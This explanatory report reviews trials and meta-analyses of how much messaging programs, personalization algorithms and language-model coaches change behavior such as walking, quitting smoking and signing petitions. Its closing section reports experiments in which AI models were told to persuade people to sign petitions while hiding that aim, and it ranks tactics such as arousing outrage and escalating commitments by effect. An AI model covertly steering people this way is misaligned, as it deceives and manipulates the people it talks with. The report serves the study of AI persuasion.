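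The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks suited to the user's current situation. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion, unless its sensors showed that the person was already walking or otherwise unavailable. The trial could therefore include as many as 7,770 randomized decisions.

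*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reported that a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to the 253 that people otherwise took in the next half hour, a 14% gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the study, a suggestion added 167 steps, but the effect shrank over the six weeks. Suggestions to walk did better than the average, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

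Even if all five daily suggestions added 35 steps each, the total would be 175 steps, or less than two minutes of walking. It could be smaller, since a suggestion may only bring forward a walk the person would have taken later, much as Nudge's reminders seem to have brought forward refills. Longer exercise trials rarely show whether an effect faded because users left or because the messages stopped working. In HeartSteps, the effect of a delivered suggestion declined even among people who were still in the study, though some may have stopped reading the notifications.

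The second version of HeartSteps added a learning algorithm. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results for eight people. Seven of them improved, and on average the eight took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than they had in a first week without suggestions. But this compares different weeks rather than randomly assigned occasions, so it also includes any effect of the weather, the rest of the app or the novelty of taking part. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long trial that randomizes suggestions throughout, which should show much more about how the effect fades.

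### Trials of learned messages

REINFORCE compared personalized texts with no texts, so it did not isolate the effect of personalization, though it is often presented as evidence for it. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) gave 60 patients electronic pill bottles and randomly assigned them to receive either daily texts chosen by an algorithm or no texts. Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points.

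After adjusting for differences between the patients, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated a gain of 13.6 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1. The adjustment doubles the estimated effect, which is a reason for caution in such a small trial. Without it, the interval runs from about −9 to +22. An exploratory analysis also suggests that there was little to personalize for many of the patients, because 16 of the 29 who received texts responded about equally well to every type of message.

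A much larger program in Singapore has the same limitation. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a 12-week trial of algorithmically chosen exercise messages with 84,764 people, some of whom received none. In one group of users, those who received messages took 179 more steps a day (3,088 against 2,909, or 6.2%). In another, they took 73 more (3,900 against 3,827, or 1.9%). These gains reflect the whole program, so the part due to personalization is probably smaller.

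DIAMANTE, a 24-week American trial, compared personalized with generic messages in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). One group received daily texts that an algorithm selected, another received texts picked at random from the same library, and a third received only a weekly question about mood. Estimated daily steps rose by 606 with the selected texts, 59 with the random texts and 136 with the weekly question.

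The gap of almost 550 steps between selected and random texts would be a large added effect, but the two groups differed in more than the choice of text. Both methods could also send no message, and the algorithm did so less often than random selection, so its group received about 18% more messages. Aguilera and colleagues also analyzed 168 people instead of the planned 276, and excluded participants with too few days of step data.

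PEARL is the best test so far because it was large and separated several kinds of personalization. Google ran it among American users of its Fitbit activity trackers who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups. One group received no messages from the study. The other three received one message a day, in the morning or afternoon, from the same library of about 155 messages on six themes.

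The three message groups differed only in how the software chose the theme and time. In one, it chose at random. In another, it favored the barriers that participants had reported in a questionnaire, and the times they preferred. In the third, an algorithm predicted which of the 12 combinations of theme and time would most increase a person's steps over the next 24 hours. It used her age, weight, past steps and other data, and the researchers retrained it every week on the whole group's results. The differences in daily steps, with approximate 95% confidence intervals, were:

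| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages vs. none | +78 (−79 to 234) | +63 (−102 to 228) |
| Questionnaire-based vs. random | −20 (−172 to 132) | +12 (−148 to 172) |
| Learned vs. random | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
| Learned vs. questionnaire-based | +238 (86 to 391) | +135 (−25 to 295) |
| Learned vs. none | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |

The questionnaire made no detectable difference. Learning clearly helped in the first month, but Lee and colleagues had chosen the second month as their main test, and by then the advantage over random messages was no longer significant. That advantage fell from 218 to 147 steps, either because the effect faded or by chance. The control group also walked about 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study, a bigger change than any of the messages produced.

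The analysis covered only 57% of the people who enrolled, because many withdrew, turned out to be ineligible or recorded too few steps. The share was similar across the groups (55% to 59%), which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. It is also unclear how much personalization the learning group received, because Lee and colleagues describe the setting for random exploration inconsistently. Depending on which description is right, the program followed its own recommendation on either 70% to 80% of days or only 20% to 30%. If the lower figure is right, a program that relied more on its predictions might have done better.

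Users' ratings did not reliably reflect how much the messages were tailored. In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learning group rated the messages' customization and relevance favorably, compared with 27% in the random group and 25% in the group with questionnaire-based messages. In the control group, which received no messages, 11% also gave favorable ratings.

### Coaches built on language models

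A language model can write a new message instead of choosing one from a library, and it can respond to whatever the user types. The scripted chatbot in the Nudge trial could do neither, and it added little to plain reminders. It is unclear from research on chatbots for quitting smoking whether these abilities make a program more effective, because most of the controlled trials with results tested older designs.

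Bloom is an exercise app with a language-model coach that helps users plan their week, adjusts the plan when something goes wrong, and writes encouraging notifications. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared the app for four weeks with a version that had no language model. Both versions included weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as users completed their plans. The 54 participants all owned an Apple Watch, which recorded their activity.

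Both groups improved, by an average of 1,680 steps a day. The estimated gain was 692 steps smaller with the coach, but the interval runs from about −1,540 to +155, so the coach could have reduced the gain or increased it slightly. By another measure, the group with the coach improved more. The share of people who exercised for at least 150 minutes a week rose from 31% to 74% with the coach and from 41% to 71% without it, a 13-point difference that amounts to three or four people.

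The coach had a clearer association with what people thought. Participants' belief that their current activity benefited their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with the coach and 0.8 without it. Users of the coach also spent more than five times as long in the app. Even so, participants mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track. Some complained that the coach accepted whatever they proposed or talked them into doing less. Jörke and colleagues designed the coach to be supportive and avoid giving orders, so the trial does not show what a model told to push users would achieve.

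*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) also compared language models with an older kind of program, a chatbot that used fixed rules to summarize people's food diaries. A second version used a language model to reword the chatbot's messages, and a third also offered counseling from a model that the researchers had trained on expert-approved responses. Eighty-one people completed the seven-week nutrition trial, logging their meals in a separate app.

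The language models had no consistent effect on how closely people kept to their dietary goals, even though judges in an earlier test had preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time. Of 18 comparisons between groups, covering calories and five nutrients, one was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Participants with access to counseling used the chatbot on more days, but their emotional well-being did not improve.

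A language model could do more than this one did. The counseling model did not use the food diaries, so it couldn't connect someone's difficulties to what she had eaten. It was also a small model, Llama 3 8B, which Li, Balloccu and colleagues chose partly for its speed.

A third study varied only the coach's empathy. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had instructions not to express empathy, another used the model's ordinary manner, and the third followed a method based on how health professionals respond to patients. Participants switched versions each week for six weeks. The analysis included 13 of the 33 people who started.

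Participants reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the ordinary one and 4,885 with the most empathetic, and none of these differences was significant. Participants' intention to follow the coach's advice and their confidence that they could both rose slightly faster over time with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. But average intention was no higher with the most empathetic version (4.23 out of 5) than with the unempathetic one (4.36). All three versions were chatbots, so the study can't show what conversation itself adds.

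In a larger trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 American students to either a well-being app with an AI chatbot or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotions, by about a third of a standard deviation, and less loneliness. The trial did not measure behavior, and comparing the app with a waiting list can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the app's exercises and rewards. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

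Reviews give a more favorable impression. Fu et al. (2026) found positive results in 98 of 120 comparisons from studies of health chatbots, though only 43 were moderate or larger, and only about a third of the studies were randomized trials. Li, Liang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which chatbots without modern language models added 735 steps a day across 19 trials. So conversation can accompany real changes in behavior. But none of the language-model trials described here showed a clear behavioral gain over a similar program without the model, and all of them used models from 2024 or 2025, which are far less capable than current ones.

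### Personalization in AI persuasion

Experiments on political opinions also suggest that knowing more about a person adds little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the participant increased its effect on opinions by less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. Training models further to persuade and instructing them on how to argue made much more difference.

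In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit particular personality traits or moral values. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that matched a person's profile were more persuasive than messages that did not. The studies mainly measured how people rated the messages and how much they said they would pay, rather than purchases or other actions.

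These findings are compatible. Matz and colleagues tested short, fixed messages, which could not adapt to the reader. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even a model given no information about a participant in advance could respond to what that person wrote, so providing such information may have added less. Neither result shows how much personalization changes what people do.

### The size of the increment

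The most reliable comparisons suggest that personalized messages add roughly 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations to the effect of generic ones. The lower figure is PEARL's 147-step advantage in its second month, divided by a standard deviation of about 2,090 steps, and the upper figure comes from Hao and colleagues. Under the logistic conversion, a gain of this size would raise the share of people who act from 50% to 53–57%, or from 5% to 5.6–6.6%. The gain in steps was much larger in DIAMANTE, which is weaker evidence because it was small and its groups received different numbers of messages.

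PEARL's second-month increment looks far larger as a ratio, mainly because random messages added so few steps. Compared with no messages, learned messages added 210 steps and random ones added 63, a ratio of more than three to one.

The range comes from programs that chose among prewritten messages or followed simple rules. It does not estimate the effect of a current model that writes its own messages, remembers months of conversation and is instructed to change someone's behavior. No trial described here compared such a model with generic messages and used recorded behavior as the outcome.

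Such a trial would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 57%, and about 3,900 in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 53%. The Gemini studies averaged about 1,100 participants each, divided among three groups. A study of that size would miss a 7-point gain from personalization about half the time and a 3-point gain far more often.

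## What could count as a ceiling

In the larger trials described so far, automated programs rarely moved more than about seven people in every hundred to act. It is tempting to call that a ceiling, an upper limit on how far automated messages can change behavior. But the word could refer to any of four numbers:

- The pooled average is the typical effect across a set of trials.
- The upper end of the prediction interval is roughly the largest effect to expect from a new program that resembles the tested ones.
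- The best tested result is the largest effect that any trial has recorded.
- The true maximum is the most that any message could achieve, including messages nobody has written yet.

An AI model could beat the average program without being remarkable. It could also beat every program ever tested and still be far below the maximum possible effect.

### One set of trials, four answers

Suppose ten trials each test a different text-message program for smokers, with about 300 people in each group. The measured increases in the quit rate are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 9 percentage points. Each result has a standard error of 2 points, so chance typically moves it about 2 points from the program's true effect.

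The average is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.8. The variance of the results is 8. Chance accounts for 4 of that (the square of 2), and the other 4 reflects real differences between the programs. The standard deviation of the true effects, written τ, is the square root of that remainder, or 2 points.

*When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula for a prediction interval, which the same paper derives by assuming that true effects follow a normal curve:

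average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE, the standard error of the average, is 0.89, and t, a multiplier that depends on the number of trials, is 2.31. The interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Pooled average | 3 points |
| Upper end of the prediction interval | 8.1 points |
| Best tested result | 9 points as measured, about 6 after correcting for luck |
| True maximum | Unknown |

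An AI model with a true effect of 7 points would be more than twice as effective as the average program, but still within the range expected of a new program.

The gap between the average and the upper end is also wide in real data. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar methods. After correction for publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than others, the average standardized difference was 0.063. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.129, which implies a range of about −0.19 to 0.32. Under the logistic conversion, the average would raise the share of people who act from 50% to 53%, and the upper end would raise it to 64%. Single programs probably vary more than this, since effects taken from meta-analyses are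 usually averages themselves.

### Why the best result overstates the best program

The program that scored 9 points in the example was probably both good and lucky. Choosing the highest of several results favors programs that got lucky, a problem known as the winner's curse. If all ten programs had a true effect of 3 points, the highest measured effect would still average about 6. With 54 such trials, it would average about 7.6.

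Statisticians correct for this by pulling each result toward the average, which they call shrinkage:

corrected effect = average + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (result − average)

Here s is the standard error of the individual trial. For the winning program, the correction gives 3 + (4/8) × 6, or 6 points. If that trial had been ten times as large, the same result would have shrunk only to about 8.5. The correction can be severe when trials are noisy. In *SAGE* (2026), a paper on choosing between prompts for AI systems, chance caused more of the variation in results than real differences did, so under the formula above a typical result would keep only about 28% of its distance from the average.

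The program with the highest measured effect may not have the highest true effect. Suppose the winning program scores 9 points but has a true effect of 6, while another program scores 5 but has a true effect of 7. The winning score is 3 points above the winner's own true effect and 2 points above the highest true effect. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that a correction suited to one of these gaps can perform poorly on the other. An evaluator who wants a benchmark from the winning program needs to correct the 3-point gap, while one who wants to know the most that any tested program achieved needs to correct the 2-point gap.

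### Messages nobody has tested

No set of trials measures the largest possible effect, because trials only provide evidence about programs like those they tested. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* makes the same point about prediction intervals, which apply to a new study only if it is "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones.

Even a large search can miss rare successes. Suppose one in every 100 possible programs has an enormous effect. Researchers who picked 54 programs at random would have a 58% chance of missing all of these. If they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that such programs make up less than about 5% of the total. Researchers also test ideas that are legal, affordable and familiar to them, rather than a random sample.

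The only limit that requires no trials is arithmetic. If 5% of people would act anyway, no program can add more than 95 points.

### The gym megastudy

A megastudy tests many programs at once, in one population and with one outcome. This removes the differences in comparators and measurement that make ordinary trials hard to compare. In the best-known example, Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2021) tried to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more often. According to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*, 30 scientists from 15 universities worked in small teams to design 54 four-week programs for 61,293 members. The programs used text reminders, weekly emails and rewards. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* counts 53 programs, probably because it leaves out the placebo program used as the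 control.

About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. For a member who would otherwise go once a week, a 27% gain is about one extra visit over the four weeks.

Luck may have inflated the best result, because it was the highest of more than 50. The winning program also paid members a small cash reward for returning after a missed workout, so its result doesn't measure the effect of messages alone.

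Only 8% of the programs, about four of them, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Others may have had lasting effects too small to detect. A program that kept half of a 9% gain, for example, would have raised visits by only 4.5%.

In a second megastudy, which offered no rewards, 28 teams wrote 22 sets of text messages encouraging flu shots for nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). All 22 outperformed sending no message. The best one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and two other studies supported similar wording, so its success was probably not just luck. Duckworth and Milkman still advise shrinking the winner's estimated effect before using it.

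### Nudges in journals and in government

Publication bias can inflate the average effect as well as the largest one. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured this in *RCTs to Scale* by comparing nudges published in academic journals with the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral science to government services. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people.

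Small samples made the bias worse. The working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), reports a median of 484 people per treatment group in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and its measured effect had to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points would therefore have reached significance only if chance had roughly tripled its measured effect.

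In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials with no significant result were about a tenth as likely to be published as those with one. Their final analysis attributes about 70% of the gap between the two averages to selective publication combined with small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, such as more face-to-face contact in the journal trials.

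Errors are also more common among the largest results. In the statistics blog post *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) checked the largest effects in the journal sample. The top three, of 43 to 51 points, all came from one study in which a person dressed as a Swedish supermarket employee told shoppers about organic bananas. The study compared sales with the previous week's instead of randomly assigning a control group. The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher whom a university had found guilty of misconduct. The seventh, recorded as 27 points, included the effect of a professional chef and ignored pre-existing differences between the schools.

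Dropping the banana study alone lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the top half of the list and agreed that the invalid results were concentrated among the largest. An evaluator who uses the largest published result as a ceiling is therefore likely to choose an invalid one.

Effects in the government trials also varied widely, and few nudges had an effect near the overall average of 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos found that a model with two groups of trials fit the results much better than a single normal curve did. About 78% of trials belonged to a group with an average effect of 0.3 points, and the rest to a group with an average of 5.1.

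DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 researchers, practitioners and others to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median prediction was 4 points, which was higher than the measured effect. Staff of nudge units came closest, with a median of about 2. An evaluator who relied on expert opinion instead of complete trial records could easily set the benchmark for ordinary influence too high.

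### The dispute over the average nudge

A larger review by Mertens and colleagues (2022) started a debate about whether nudges work at all. It combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average standardized difference of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an average of 0.04, with an interval of 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.11. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections for publication bias and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

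Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both reanalyses depend on an assumption about unobserved results. About 91% of the observed effects are positive. If true effects follow a normal curve centered near zero, many negative results must be missing. But the same pattern could arise if nudges seldom backfire, most do little and a few work very well. The published data can't show which explanation is right.

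The dispute is about the average effect, and neither side's figure sets a ceiling. Replication Index recovered two standard deviations for the true effects, about 0.3 and 0.5, from the two critical models. The corresponding 95% ranges extend up to about 0.6 and 1.0. An effect of 0.6 would raise the share of people who act from 50% to roughly 76%, and an effect of 1.0 would raise it to roughly 85%. Assuming severe publication bias, Szaszi and colleagues report a range of plus or minus 1.00 around an average of 0.08, but they caution that much of this spread may itself come from publication bias.

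These upper ends are also a poor guide to the effects of messages, because the database included changes to people's surroundings. In one study, a cafeteria served larger portions and customers ate more. The standardized difference was 3.08 for the main dish, mostly because everyone who finished the dish got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation very small. The standardized difference for calories in the whole meal was about 0.80.

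Messages are more like the nudges that provided information or assistance than those that rearranged people's choices. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the average effects of informational and assistance nudges from 0.25 and 0.22 to almost zero, and the average for nudges that rearranged choices from 0.58 to 0.12. They still found evidence that effects varied within every category except finance, so some informational nudges may work even if the average one does not.

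### Paying people to quit smoking

Money can change behavior more than messages do. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* describes a trial that offered smokers up to $750 to quit. After 12 months, 14.7% of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0% of those who were not. This 9.7-point gain is more than three times the 3-point gain from a typical text program. It is also larger than the 5.8-point gain from text messages in txt2stop, where the control group's quit rate was almost the same, although the two trials enrolled different people and measured quitting at different times.

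Payment does not always work so well. *Vaping cessation interventions* cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies that found high-certainty evidence that incentives help people quit in the long term. But it also describes a 2024 trial of 320 smokers on low incomes in which incentives made no significant difference at 26 weeks. Everyone in that trial already received counseling and medication, so the trial tested what incentives added to substantial help.

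The payment trial shows that an intervention can have a larger effect on smoking than txt2stop did. But about 85% of the people offered up to $750 did not quit, so the difficulty of quitting accounts for part of the apparent limit on what messages can achieve.

### How much the tested limits reveal

The tested limits are some evidence of a ceiling because many capable people tried to exceed them. Dozens of scientists competed to design the best gym program or flu-shot message, and the samples were large enough to detect modest gains. The nudge units kept records of their failures, so their results aren't subject to publication bias. If ordinary messages could easily change the behavior of 30 people in every 100, some of these teams would probably have found one that did.

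Testing more programs might also add little. If true effects follow a normal distribution with an average of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2, the best of 10 programs will have a true effect of about 6 points on average. The best of 1,000 will have about 9.5, and the best of 10,000 about 10.7, so testing a thousand times as many programs would raise the maximum by less than 5 points.

That calculation depends heavily on the normal curve, which fit the government trials poorly. Suppose instead that one program in 1,000 has an effect of 30 points. A search of 10 programs would almost certainly miss such a program, while a search of 10,000 would include about ten. Trials of a few dozen programs can't show which distribution is right, and the difference matters most for software that can write thousands of messages cheaply.

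The many designers were also not fully independent, because they worked under shared rules. Duckworth and Milkman note that a megastudy must standardize details such as the number of texts, which excludes ideas that don't fit. The megastudies they reviewed mostly tested online activities, messages and small incentives for at most a month or two. DellaVigna and Linos asked nudge-unit staff and academics to rate, out of 5, how close each trial came to the design its creators had wanted. Staff typically answered 3, while most academics answered 4 or 5.

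Most designs were also tested only once, without being revised and retested on the same problem. DellaVigna and Linos consider 1.4 points a likely lower bound on what behavioral science can do, partly because later designers can build on the most successful nudges. A chatbot that gets feedback within minutes on whether people act could go through many rounds of revision and testing in a day. None of the gym programs, flu-shot texts or government nudges could do this, and they all predate current language models.

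The trials therefore support a limit only for the kinds of programs they tested. If a new set of prewritten texts raised verified quitting by 15 percentage points, more than the $750 offer did, error or luck would be a more likely explanation than a breakthrough. The same result from an AI model that converses and adapts would also justify checking the data, but past trials give much less reason to dismiss it. Repeating the test with new participants would help show whether the effect was real, since a lucky result would probably shrink much more than a real effect.

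## Attitudes, intentions and actions

The trials described so far recorded actions (quitting, refills and steps). Most experiments on AI persuasion have recorded opinions instead, because ratings take seconds to collect and it can take months to check whether someone acted. To compare these experiments with the trials, an evaluator would need to know how much action follows from a given change of opinion. Psychologists have studied this relationship for decades, and in 2026 researchers tested it with AI models and real petitions.

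### Three outcomes

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) defines an attitude as a person's overall evaluation of something and an intention as a decision to act. An action is what the person then does.

Suppose a man named Sam talks with a chatbot about giving blood. Beforehand he rates blood donation 4 out of 7, and he has no plans to donate. The conversation could change any one of the three outcomes alone:

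- Attitude: facts about shortages raise his rating to 6, but he hates needles and still doesn't plan to go.
- Intention: his rating stays at 4, but he decides to join some colleagues who are donating on Friday. On Friday he is too busy.
- Action: his rating and plans are the same after the chat, but the chatbot has booked him an appointment. When the reminder arrives, he goes because canceling would be awkward.

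Sam could also approve of blood donation but dislike the idea of giving blood himself. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, distinguish general attitudes, which concern a thing or a cause, from attitudes toward performing an act. They found that interventions aimed at attitudes toward the act change behavior more than those aimed at general attitudes.

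Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act but don't. According to the US National Cancer Institute, many people who say they intend to be screened for cancer never go, while those who say they don't intend to go very rarely do. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* puts the gap for exercise at 48% and attributes it to people who intend to exercise but don't.

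### How much behavior changes when intentions do

A correlation between intention and behavior doesn't show that changing people's intentions would change their behavior, since people who already exercise usually intend to continue. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behavior across hundreds of studies, but only 0.22 after accounting for past behavior. Experiments that change people's intentions are better evidence of whether their behavior changes as a result.

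*Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, significantly changed their intentions and then measured their behavior. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. Under the logistic conversion, this is like raising the share of people who intend to act from 50% to 77%, and the share who do act from 50% to 66%.

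The link was weaker for exercise. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, found 11 similar experiments, in which intentions rose by 0.45 (interval 0.30 to 0.60) but exercise rose by only 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23). They concluded that the link between intention and exercise may be too weak to matter in practice.

Conner and Norman broadly confirm these results. They conclude that medium-sized changes in attitudes or intentions produce small changes in behavior, and they describe two further reviews of experiments:

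| Experiments | What the treatment changed | Change in behavior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviors (Webb and Sheeran) | Intention, 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 11 on exercise (Rhodes and Dickau) | Intention, 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |
| 25 on exercise or diet (Conner and Norman) | Intention, 0.64 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 87 treatments, various behaviors (Conner and Norman) | Attitude, 0.47 | 0.38 | 81% |

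The ratios are rough. All four reviews included only treatments that had significantly changed the attitude or intention, so luck probably inflated some of those changes. The reviews did not select treatments by their effect on behavior, and this difference would make the ratios too low, although publication bias may also have inflated the effects on behavior. In the last row, some studies may have measured intentions but not behavior, so the two averages may not come from the same studies.

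Treatments can also change behavior without changing intentions much. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which intentions hardly changed (0.07) but behavior changed by 0.20. If behavior had changed 55% as much as intentions, it would have changed by only 0.04. The treatments may have made people more confident that they could do what they already intended.

Still, experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's review and 0.50 in Rhodes and Dickau's. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would be no linear relationship.

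### The appeal of a fixed discount

Given these averages, an evaluator might estimate a model's effect on behavior by multiplying its effect on attitudes by a fixed fraction. Suppose a model changes attitudes by 0.40 standard deviations. If 55% of that carries over to behavior, the effect on behavior is 0.22 standard deviations, which would raise a baseline of 10% to about 14%. The evaluator could then use the many existing studies of opinions without the expense of measuring behavior.

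A fixed discount would also preserve rankings, so the model that changed attitudes most would change actions most. The best support comes from O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The advantage of one version over another was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behavior. O'Keefe concludes that designers can accurately pretest messages by asking people what they intend to do.

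### The petition experiments

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same people. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK, about 3,200 of whom took part in both.

Participants first rated a real petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth instead had a neutral conversation on a topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

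Afterward, everyone rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it. Participants who said yes counted as signers only if they also entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization, and submitted the form.

The neutral conversation controls for the experience of chatting with an AI, but not for hearing the case for the petition. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the Gemini studies, whose control group read one-sided cards.

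In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants could also donate part of a study bonus of 50p to £4. Those in the persuasive conversations gave 8p more on average, and the share of the bonus they gave was 4.9 points higher. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the petition's organization rather than switch it to another charity. The effect was much weaker on a tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organization. The persuasive conversations added 2.3 clicks, and this difference was not statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

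In the second experiment, with 9,950 people in March 2026, signing rose by 19.7 points. The share of participants who directed a 25p donation to the organization rose by 6.1 points. This experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, each with about 1,000 people:

| Instructions to the model | Gain in signing |
|---|---|
| Use any mix of the strategies below | 23.7 points |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
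| Build from small verbal commitments to a pledge | 20.6 points |
| Arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Have the person imagine regretting not acting | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 points |

The mixed strategy may not be better than planning, since groups of this size can easily differ by 4 points through chance. The 7.5-point gap between the mixed strategy and the facts is harder to attribute to chance.

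The choice of strategy doesn't fully explain why the second experiment had larger effects. In both experiments, some models were told to give facts about the issue, and this raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The newer models or the two new petitions may account for that difference. Neither experiment included a model that asked people to sign without making a case, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the request alone.

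The second experiment is hard to reconcile with a fixed discount. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, and 55% of that is 0.08, which would raise signing by at most 4 percentage points, whatever the baseline. Signing actually rose by 19.7 points, a standardized difference of at least 0.44, so the effect on action was about three times the effect on attitudes. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, including some that did not significantly change attitudes, which an evaluator who looked only at opinions would have concluded did not work.

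### Comparing effects on attitudes and on signing

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conditions with the largest effects on attitudes produced the most signatures. They compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three types of prompt), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight conditions in the second, one for each strategy, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero.

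Although thousands of people took part, the correlations were estimated from only 15 and eight data points. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.78 in the second. Both include the 0.50 that Rhodes and Dickau found across exercise experiments. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so chance would typically have moved its effect on signing by about 2 points. Such random error pulls a correlation toward zero. The experiments found no evidence of a link, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

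The results for factual information are stronger evidence, because they come from comparing large, randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, prompts to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Signing rose by about 12 points with the facts and 13 with the random prompts, whereas under a fixed discount the facts should have had almost three times the effect of the random prompts.

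In the second experiment, facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also had larger effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

These findings don't necessarily contradict O'Keefe. He found that intentions were an especially good guide to behavior, and the petition experiments reported effects on attitudes and actions but not on intentions. A ranking that holds on average across hundreds of studies can also fail for the few models or prompts an evaluator wants to compare.

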